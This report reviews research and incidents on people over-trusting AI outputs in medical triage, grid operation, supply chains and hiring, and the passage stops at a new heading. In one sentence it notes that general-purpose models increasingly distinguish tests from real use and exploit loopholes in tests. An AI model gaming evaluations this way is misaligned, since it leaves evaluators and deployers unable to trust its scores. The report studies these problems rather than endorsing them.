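# Over-trust in AI systems in triage, power grids, supply chains and hiring, and how its harm builds up unseen

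## What over-trust is, and where AI enters these decisions

Over-trust in an AI system means expecting its output to be more reliable than it is for the task and cases at hand. Psychologists and engineers first studied over-trust before modern AI, in cockpits, control rooms and factories where people worked with automatic equipment that was usually right. It now concerns anyone who uses an AI system's output to make important decisions, such as how soon a patient sees a doctor, how to keep a power grid stable, how much stock to order or which applicants to interview. These systems can help people make better decisions, and people sometimes trust them too little.

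A case from a Swiss hospital shows over-trust in one patient. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a man of 63 who had several spells of double vision in the days after a heart procedure. The doctor who performed the procedure called the symptom a harmless after-effect and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it came back. When it did, the man already suspected a stroke, but he hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. He asked ChatGPT (version 3.5) whether visual disturbances were possible after the procedure, and it answered that they were and that most such disturbances pass on their own. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood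 supply to part of the brain that can precede a stroke. He went home two days later with no lasting damage.

The chatbot was not the only cause. A doctor had already reassured the man, and the chatbot's answer included advice to tell his physician. When Saenger and colleagues instead asked the same chatbot whether the symptom could be a stroke, its answer urged immediate care. Still, the man had a doctor's instruction for exactly this event and a suspicion of his own that pointed the same way, and he set both aside for an answer he later called a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment". The model is long out of date, but the pattern may persist. NDTV's *Can AI Medical Advice Be Dangerous?* reports a July 2026 lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly played down his symptoms in the weeks before doctors found blood clots in both his lungs. OpenAI replies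 that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional medical advice.

### Trust and reliance

In this report, trust is a user's expectation that a system will give the right output when a mistake matters. Reliance is acting on that output. The distinction follows Lee and See (2004). *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and describes how workload, time and self-confidence can affect whether a user's reliance matches their trust.

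A triage nurse may doubt the urgency score on her screen but enter it anyway, because the waiting room is full and an override (a decision to depart from the system's output) needs a written reason. She relies on the score without trusting it. IBTimes UK's *Brazilian Woman Dies After AI Flags Her as Too Low a Priority* describes a lawsuit in the state of Minas Gerais over the death of a 32-year-old woman who had waited five days for an intensive care bed. Her family says that her doctors pressed for the transfer, but the state's bed-management system kept her severity score at 6.8 when it should have been 10, and patients with higher scores moved ahead of her. The state health department maintains that transfers depend strictly on finding a vacancy. If the family is right, the doctors had to rely on a score they did not trust.

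People can also trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust automation and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. Researchers can therefore infer little about what people will do from a questionnaire about trust, or about what people believe from a log of accepted outputs. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Twenty of those studies used novices, so the results may not carry over to nurses or grid engineers.

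Over-reliance is acting on a wrong output that the user could have recognised as wrong. Raees and Papangelis use the term more broadly, for any acceptance of incorrect advice. The narrower sense excludes users who had no means of spotting the error, since more care would have changed nothing. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits the narrower sense, in which a programmer accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite knowing enough to reject it. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting a right output in favour of one's own worse judgement.

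Even the narrow term "over-reliance" can mislead. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that it suggests the wrong cause and so leads organisations to the wrong remedy, because training and new procedures do not address every mechanism behind the errors. The term describes an act without specifying whether laziness, overload, a badly designed screen or a manager's target caused it.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability from case to case. Lee and See say that trust has good resolution when it varies with small differences in capability, and specificity when it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. A demand forecast may be accurate in ordinary weeks but poor around public holidays. A planner who trusts it moderately all year has about the right level of trust on average, but trusts it too little in ordinary weeks and too much around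 holidays.

General-purpose AI makes this harder because a system's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading systems answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in a picture.

### Commission, omission and the older vocabulary

A commission error is a mistake made by following wrong advice, and an omission error is a mistake made by failing to act because the system raised no alarm. A triage nurse makes a commission error when she sends a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room because the system suggested a low urgency. She makes an omission error when she fails to recheck a patient with a spreading infection because no warning has appeared. In a grid control room, an engineer makes a commission error by carrying out a recommended switching operation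 that overloads a line, and an omission error by missing an overload because the alarm software has stopped working.

Omission errors can last a long time. In a case that Lee and See cite, the automatic navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The crew assumed all was well because the display showed no sign of trouble, rather than following bad advice in the ordinary sense.

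Both kinds of error fit a scheme that Parasuraman and Riley (1997) set out for automation in general. They distinguished use, which is voluntarily turning automation on or off, from three ways automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. The Brazilian allegation, if true, is closer to abuse than to misuse.

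Seven years later, Lee and See returned to misuse and disuse and asked how to match people's reliance on automation to what it can do. Their answer centred on trust. Trust that exceeds the system's capability tends to lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it tends to lead to disuse. They gave disuse as much weight as misuse, and their examples include paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Their aim was appropriate reliance, rather than more or less trust in general.

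### Four kinds of decision

In clinical triage the AI produces an urgency level, such as go to the emergency department now, see a doctor this week, or stay at home. In a hospital, a nurse typically sees a suggested level and approves or changes it. On a telephone line, a call handler works through the questions the software puts on the screen. With a public chatbot, the patient decides alone. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked through medical scenarios with a chatbot's help, and only 43% chose the right next step. The chatbot's advice depended heavily on what they typed. In one life-threatening scenario, it advised a participant who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" to go to the emergency room, but advised another, who left out that phrase, to take aspirin and rest. OpenAI objects that the experiment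 used an older version of ChatGPT, and Robert Wachter, a doctor at UC San Francisco, argues that where care is hard to afford or reach, such advice is still substantially better than none.

Grid operators have to keep generation and demand in balance at every moment. AI can give them forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, alarms when equipment nears a limit, and recommended actions such as changing a power station's output. An engineer decides whether to carry out each recommendation. With alarms, the same engineer acts as a monitor, doing other work unless an alarm sounds.

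In supply chains, AI forecasts how much of each product will sell in each place, or calculates an order quantity from that forecast. A large retailer has far more combinations of product and shop than its planners could inspect. Often the software places routine orders itself and passes unusual ones to a planner, who approves a few orders and at best monitors the rest. A wrong order results in an empty shelf or a full warehouse weeks later, when it may be hard to tell the mistake from bad luck.

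Hiring systems produce a score, a ranking or a rejection. A recruiter who reads down a ranked list decides about the applicants near the top and approves the exclusion of those further down without looking at them. When the software rejects people automatically, no person approves the decision. The employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

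AI's role in a decision can differ in practice from its role on paper. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* treats the level of automation as one of the main dilemmas for designers, with full automation often best for rigid tasks where failure is unlikely. None of the four settings fits that description, so organisations keep a person in the process. Whether that person's approval is a decision or a formality is a question of fact. The law firm Weightmans, in *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), expects coroners to ask hospitals whether the output was "advisory or determinative".

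### Missed cases, false alarms and base rates

A system that looks for something can miss a case that is there (a false negative) or flag one that is not (a false positive). In triage, a false negative is an emergency that the system rates as minor. In hiring, where the system looks for suitable applicants, it is a suitable applicant who is rejected. A sales forecast errs by being too high or too low, but a system that warns when stock will run out can make both kinds of error. Making a system more sensitive reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

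How much to trust a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that actually have the feature being screened for. Suppose a system screens 1,000 cases, of which 50 are serious, and flags 90% of the serious cases and 10% of the others.

| Illustration: 1,000 cases | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not serious | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

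Only 45 of the 140 flags are real, about one in three. If serious cases were ten times rarer, the same system would be right in about one flag in 23. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) say this is usual for automated warnings, because the danger is so rare that even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold gives mostly false ones. They add that operators often respond slowly or not at all. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate.

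The unflagged cases have the opposite effect. A user who accepts the absence of a flag is right 855 times in 860 and sees almost nothing that would lower their trust, although the system has missed one serious case in ten. Users of a single system can therefore learn to ignore its warnings while still assuming that unflagged cases are not serious.

A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The system in the illustration is right in 90% of cases, while a device that never flagged anyone would be right in 95%. The meaning of a published error rate likewise depends on which cases it covers. KIOS reports a second study, in which chatbots rated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were. That figure is not the error rate for all the questions people ask, because it covers only emergencies. OpenAI disputes that the test resembled real use.

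### Two claims to examine

One claim about these four settings is that people trust the systems they use more than the systems' reliability warrants. To establish this, a researcher has to know how often users expect the system to be right and how often it is right on the cases they bring to it. A single case report, such as the Swiss one, contains neither rate. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 reports from the public AI Incident Database and had three language models pick out those that involved over-reliance. The yearly number of these reports has risen since 2015, but so has the use of AI, and the database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

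The other claim is that the resulting harm builds up unseen. Healthcare IT News' *Safety concerns raised about software used to triage NHS 111 calls* reports that coroners had linked 11 deaths to safety concerns about NHS Pathways, the software behind England's 111 and 999 phone lines. NHS England called such incidents extremely rare, given more than 16 million calls a year. The count includes only deaths that reached a coroner who connected them with the software and wrote to the authorities. It doesn't prove that the software caused each death, and it leaves out any deaths that nobody connected with the software.

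Even less has been recorded about newer AI tools. Weightmans wrote in November 2026 that coroners' reports raising concerns about AI "seem likely to start appearing", and advised hospitals to record which product and version they were using, so that they could work out its part in a death months or years later. Without such records, incident counts are likely to be low whether the harm is rare or merely unnoticed. Telling the two apart requires checking outputs that people accepted and counting how many were wrong.

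## How trust comes to exceed what a system supports

Few users of an AI system go back and count the errors in the outputs they accepted. Most judge the system by the mistakes they notice, so their trust can gradually exceed its reliability. When a new system gives several right answers in a row, the user comes to expect more. Checking takes time and has found no errors, so the user checks less. More mistakes then go unnoticed, which makes the system look more reliable and raises trust again. This can happen even if the user is neither lazy nor naive and the system gets no worse.

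### Noticed errors and true errors

The gap between how reliable a system is and how reliable it looks comes from a single multiplication:

noticed error rate = true error rate × share of errors noticed

Suppose a system gives a wrong output in 8% of cases and a user notices 20% of those errors. The user then notices an error in 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.016 of cases, or 1.6%, so the system looks 98.4% reliable to them when it is actually 92% reliable. Over 50 uses, the system makes four errors on average. The chance that the user notices no errors in those uses is 0.984⁵⁰, or about 45%, while the chance that the system makes none is under 2%.

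| Illustration: 8% of outputs are wrong | Noticed error rate | How reliable the system looks | Chance of noticing no error in 50 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User notices every error | 8% | 92% | 1.5% |
| User notices 50% of errors | 4% | 96% | 13% |
| User notices 20% of errors | 1.6% | 98.4% | 45% |
| User notices 10% of errors | 0.8% | 99.2% | 67% |
| User notices 5% of errors | 0.4% | 99.6% | 82% |

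As a user checks less, they move down the table, and the system seems to improve at each row. A sensible user will then check even less, because the value of a check depends on the chance that the output is wrong, the chance that the check would reveal the error, and the harm this would avoid. In the illustration, a user who believes that 1.6% of outputs are wrong, when the true figure is 8%, values each check at a fifth of its real worth.

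All this assumes that users don't find out whether each output was right. If they were told after every case, they would learn of every error, however little they checked. Power grid operators come close to this, because they can compare a forecast of electricity demand with the actual demand a day later. An employer gets no such feedback on the applicants it rejects.

The formula also leaves out mistaken suspicion, where a user mistakes a correct output for an error. Suppose the user in the illustration wrongly faults 7% of the correct outputs. That adds about 6.4 percentage points (0.92 × 0.07) to the error rate they perceive, bringing it to 8%. Their overall trust would be about right, although they would be wrong about most of the outputs they had faulted. A user more suspicious than that would trust the system too little. The 45% figure applies only if errors are scattered at random.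 If errors are concentrated in one rare kind of case, more users will go 50 uses without encountering any.

### Evidence for the steps

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes and appraises an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues (2023) designed to build trust in a system before introducing errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

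Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. These drops are measured from accuracy with right suggestions rather than unaided accuracy, so they include whatever help the right suggestions gave. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals did measure unaided accuracy. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, right advice helped them greatly and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

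Dratsch and colleagues' results are strong evidence that radiologists will follow wrong suggestions, but weaker evidence that ten right answers created the trust, because no comparison group saw a wrong answer early on. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of Alzheimer's diagnosis, describes an experiment in which researchers varied the order in which physicians saw right and wrong diagnostic suggestions. The order had no effect on whether the physicians accepted later suggestions. This result counts against the idea that a few early successes are enough to create trust, though a short test cannot show what happens over months of daily use.

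The link from trust to reliance has better support. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked 20 medical doctors to diagnose 30 written cases each, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The assistant was correct about 71% of the time, and the doctors alone about 74%. After each case, the doctor learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. In cases where they had first disagreed with the assistant, doctors switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. In the same set of cases, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

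This is a correlation, and doctors who trust the assistant more may also be less sure of their own knowledge. Still, these doctors learned the answer each time and could lower their trust after a mistake, an opportunity that users who never learn the answer don't have.

None of these experiments followed users through the whole loop. Doing so would mean observing them for months without telling them the outcomes, and measuring their trust, their checking and the errors they missed. The full loop is therefore inferred, with evidence for only some of its parts.

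### Why people check so little

Some AI outputs are very easy to check. If an AI marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at it. But checking a suggested diagnosis for a patient with a long history and several symptoms can take nearly as much reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests this difference is one reason AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but says nobody has tested the idea. It fits a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify.

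When the workload is heavy, the time for any check has to come from another patient or another order. But experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, with hurried people relying more on automation in some and less in others. In the clearest recent test, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. Each expert judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

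The AI made the experts more accurate overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. It also matters for treatment whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. Experts changed their answer on this to agree with the AI in 67 of the 560 judgements they made with it, and the AI was wrong in 38 of those 67.

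Those 38 cases, about 7% of the total, fit the narrow definition of over-reliance well, because the expert had already judged the same image correctly without help. The rate must be higher among cases where this error was possible, since the 560 judgements in the total include many where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. But no group repeated the task without the AI, so some experts may simply have changed their minds on a second look at a borderline image.

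These reversals happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The countdown may have made them worse, since the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without, although 19 cases is a small sample for a comparison. Across the whole experiment, the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate under the countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without. They also felt more confident with the AI than alone, and relied on it more when they felt confident. More experienced experts relied on it less. However, a ten-second countdown is an unusual kind of pressure, and a pathologist with forty slides left at six in the evening may respond differently.

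Fluent wording is a cause of over-trust specific to language models. A model can write a wrong diagnosis in the same confident prose as a right one, so readers can't spot the error from the style. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* cites opinion papers and surveys that warn that doctors, especially less experienced ones, may accept answers too soon for this reason. The concern is plausible, but Sánchez found no study that tested it directly, for example by giving people the same wrong advice in fluent and halting language.

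A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors trained in the use of AI still follow a language model's mistakes. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical resources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

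Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because only three of the second group's six cases contained it. If the second group did as well as the first on the other three, the flawed advice lowered its scores by about twice the average difference.

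The physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and were testing the doctors. A more serious limit is that every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not fully protect this group but cannot show whether it helped.

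Fluency and faith in machines may also get too much of the blame. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount either way. Part of what looks like over-trust in AI may therefore be the ordinary way an uncertain person takes advice.

Trust can also be too high before a person has used the system, because an accuracy figure from a vendor or a published test describes only the cases in that test. For example, the developers of the AI in the pathology experiment trained it on one collection of breast cancer images. When Rosbach and colleagues ran it on the study's images, which came from three collections, it was highly accurate on about half and made substantial errors on the rest. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for general-purpose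 models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model performs at work.

Trust can exceed what a system supports for a long time, as it did with the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge a system's performance across a whole hospital.

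Clinicians may notice a large share of false alerts, because a nurse who answers one finds a patient without sepsis. They may notice almost none of the missed cases, because a missed case looks like an infection that got worse.

Accountability rules can also favour agreement. A person who accepts an output often has only to click, while one who overrides it may have to write an explanation and, if the patient is harmed or the shipment goes wrong, will be the only person named on the decision. Malpractice law does not clearly favour agreement, since, according to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. England's NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites. The article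 advises doctors to record their reasons for accepting AI advice as well as for rejecting it, which would remove some of the imbalance. How strongly accountability affects reliance is still uncertain, because the case for it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

### What the output leaves out

Omission errors are harder to study than cases where people follow wrong advice, but they matter at least as much. An eye-tracking experiment from 2026 gives some idea of their size. Taib and colleagues had ten experienced breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service interpret 60 examinations, once with AI prompts and once without. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. Sánchez treats the result as a signal rather than a measurement, because the study was small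 and the researchers included more AI errors than a clinic would see.

Written summaries can cause the same problem and make it harder to catch. Suppose a patient tells a psychologist that he plans to hurt his brother, which in many places the psychologist must report. An AI tool listens to the session and drafts notes that accurately cover the patient's sleep, mood and medication but leave out the threat. If the psychologist checks each sentence, she will find no errors. To catch the omission, she has to compare the notes with her own memory of the session or with the recording, which would take as long to go through as the session did. She is most likely to skip this comparison when the tool's notes have been good for months.

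The example is hypothetical, but real AI note-taking tools make similar errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews of these tools in healthcare that found omitted content, statements attributed to the wrong person and subtle fabrications. None of the tools was consistently free of errors. In tests of AI-written clinical summaries, the rates of omission and fabrication were small but not trivial. Those rates do not show how often the missing item was a danger that somebody had a duty to report, and a low overall rate could still include some very serious omissions.

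van Zyl also worries that psychologists will move from writing notes to lightly editing them. An editor works on the text in front of them, and an omission leaves no text to work on. A colleague who takes over the patient is in a worse position still. They were not in the room and have only the note. The same thing could happen when an AI summarises a shift in a grid control room and leaves out a faulty relay.

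### From the laboratory to practice

Researchers were measuring the effect of wrong computer advice on clinicians long before language models. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues in which clinicians abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, close to the 7% that Rosbach and colleagues found themselves. They also cite a meta-analysis, taken from a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which erroneous advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26% relative to the clinicians' existing error rate. The underlying studies covered tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs, with software far simpler than today's.

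These figures, and those from Dratsch and colleagues, measure how people respond when an output is wrong. They are not rates of harm, because how often people act on wrong outputs at work also depends on how often the system errs. In the illustration, 8% of outputs are wrong and the user notices 20% of those. If the user follows every wrong output they miss, they do so in 0.08 × 0.80, or 6.4%, of cases. In the test by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the 40 suggestions, or 30%, were wrong, so the same user would follow a wrong one in 24% of cases.

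People may also respond differently outside the laboratory, and it is hard to say in which direction. In an experiment, people who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes are fairly likely to grow suspicious, which may make them more careful than they would be at work. But knowing that no patient is involved may make them less careful. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment earned two dollars plus ten cents for each right answer.

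*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) suggests that artificial experimental settings exaggerate automation bias. It examined why some experiments detect the bias and others do not, and counted nine that did and four that did not. In five of the nine, the participants were online crowd workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave experts work unlike their own, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Studies found much weaker evidence of bias when experts did tasks that matched their jobs, and all four studies that found no bias had that design.

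Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly and so did the minimum. This is reasonable, but the studies also differed in many other respects, including task difficulty, and the survey's subtotals add up to ten rather than nine. The mammography experiments are also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the radiologists and screening staff were experts doing a version of their own job, and wrong or missing prompts still affected them badly. Familiarity with a task evidently does not protect people by itself. Having a real patient might, but experiments with test images cannot settle that.

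Experience seems to help people resist wrong advice. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists did twice as well as the least experienced when given wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a later simulation in which 20 radiology trainees received risk estimates from a language model. The more senior trainees had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias, but the sample was small and the cases were written descriptions rather than images. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do this most. Experts may therefore follow less wrong advice partly because they follow less advice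 of any kind, including good advice.

Evidence of over-reliance in actual care is scarce. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. These were real prescriptions, so over-reliance does occur outside the laboratory. Inexperienced radiologists went wrong much more often when the simulated AI gave bad suggestions, but the two tasks are too different for a close comparison.

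The missed cancers in the eye-tracking study can be compared with results from a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women. Sánchez reports that cancers found between screening rounds, which include those the readers had missed, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Some readers may have checked images less carefully when the AI had not flagged them, but if so, the cancers it helped them find appear to have offset those they missed as a result.

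## When following the system helps and when it harms

AI prompts can lead a breast-screening reader to find one cancer and overlook another, so their value depends on the balance of the two effects. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient must be seen at once, three numbers determine that balance: the system's accuracy (a), the share of its right outputs that the person follows (f1), and the share of its wrong outputs that the person follows (f0). The person ends up right by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice:

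joint accuracy = a × f1 + (1 − a) × (1 − f0)

Suppose the system is right in 92% of cases, and the person follows 98% of its right outputs and 80% of its wrong ones. Joint accuracy is then 0.92 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.9176, or about 91.8%. If the person alone would be right 85% of the time, using the system cuts their errors by almost half.

Some new errors are not visible in the total. Counting them also requires the person's unaided accuracy on the cases the system gets wrong. Suppose that is 70%.

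| Illustration: errors in 10,000 decisions | System right (9,200 cases) | System wrong (800 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1,260 | 240 | 1,500 |
| Person with system | 184 | 640 | 824 |
| Difference | 1,076 fewer | 400 more | 676 fewer |
| Following every output | 0 | 800 | 800 |

The system prevents about 1,076 errors and creates 400. Those 400 are over-reliance in the narrow sense, because the person would have decided those cases correctly alone. They make up 71% of the 560 cases in which the system was wrong and the person alone would have been right. The 80% figure for f0 is higher because it includes 240 cases in which the person would have made the same mistake anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes more generally that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice.

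An acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of how well people rely on a system. The person in the illustration overrides 344 of 10,000 outputs, an acceptance rate of 96.6%. With that many overrides, joint accuracy could be anywhere from 88.6%, if every override were wrong, to 95.4%, if every one were right. The range widens as people override more. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow two-thirds of its recommendations. They could be right in every case or in only a third. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

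### What full deference does and does not show

In the illustration, following every output gives 92% accuracy, compared with 91.8% when a person checks the outputs. In every 10,000 decisions, the person corrects 160 of the system's errors but rejects 184 right outputs, which adds 24 errors overall. In a yes-or-no decision, a check raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, and here 47% are.

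This result is narrow, since the check would do more good than harm if the person caught 25% of the wrong outputs instead of 20%. The illustration still shows why it is hard to do better than a good system. When the person and the system disagree, the system is right 69% of the time (1,260 of 1,820 cases), so a person who knows only that they disagree does best to accept the system's answer. To do better, they need more information, such as knowing that the system handles a certain kind of patient badly.

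*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people's results with what they would achieve alone, what the AI would achieve alone, and the best anyone could achieve by combining the two sets of predictions. In the illustration, the best combined result is 92% for a person who has only the two answers to go on. It rises towards 97.6% for a person who can always tell which of two conflicting answers is right.

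Achieving high accuracy by deferring to a system is also different from having calibrated trust in it. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well while merely complying with it. Their performance would drop if the system became less accurate.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) reports the study of 223 healthcare professionals mentioned earlier. Physicians and nurses judged from photographs whether wounds showed maceration, which is skin damage from prolonged moisture. They did this first alone and then with an AI recommendation, making 1,338 decisions in all. A correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a right decision by ten, so someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would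 be right about 94% of the time. A wrong recommendation reduced accuracy. Longer work experience multiplied the odds of a right decision by only 1.89.

Overall, the AI made no clear difference because it improved some decisions and worsened others. Participants' trust in AI also had no significant effect on their accuracy, possibly because people who trust AI more follow more of both its right and wrong recommendations.

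Wrong AI advice can harm people's judgment more than correct advice improves it. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive-care cases and rate how concerned they were about each patient. The three researchers summarize the study in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A 100% decline would mean that their ratings no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases, and a larger decline would mean that they were more concerned about the patients who were not emergencies.

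The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so in principle each could have covered for the other. Instead, misleading predictions led participants to misjudge cases they would otherwise have got right. The screen also showed vital signs and laboratory results, and some versions had AI annotations pointing to the relevant data. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes Rayo saying that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

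How much this matters depends on how often the predictions mislead. As a rough estimate using the middle of each range, gains of 60% and losses of 108% would cancel out if about 36% of predictions were badly misleading. Below that share, the tool would improve average performance but still cause nurses to miss some emergencies they would have recognised without it, which is why Morey and his colleagues object to average scores. However, their figures describe the two extremes, and most participants were students.

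In both of these experiments, the wrong advice may have coincided with mistakes people would have made anyway. A randomised simulation in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often that happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose illnesses were hard to diagnose. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, while in the other 120 it produced its suggestions where the doctor could not see them.

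Doctors listed up to three diagnoses, and after statistical adjustment the list included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference was inconclusive. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, and doctors who could not see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). Counting every match as over-reliance would therefore have greatly exaggerated the problem. The adjusted difference between these two rates, 17 percentage points, might be due to chance, since its confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to nearly 37 points.

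The assistant appeared to help most with the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do harm in the easiest quarter, where it fell by 8. That drop resembles the nurses' losses on cases they found easy. But Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how badly the unassisted doctors did in the same experiment, so cases in which those doctors were merely unlucky would count as hard, and the assistant would seem to help with them. The doctors could not look anything up in either condition, so the study doesn't compare the assistant with normal practice. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

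### Trials of doctors with language models

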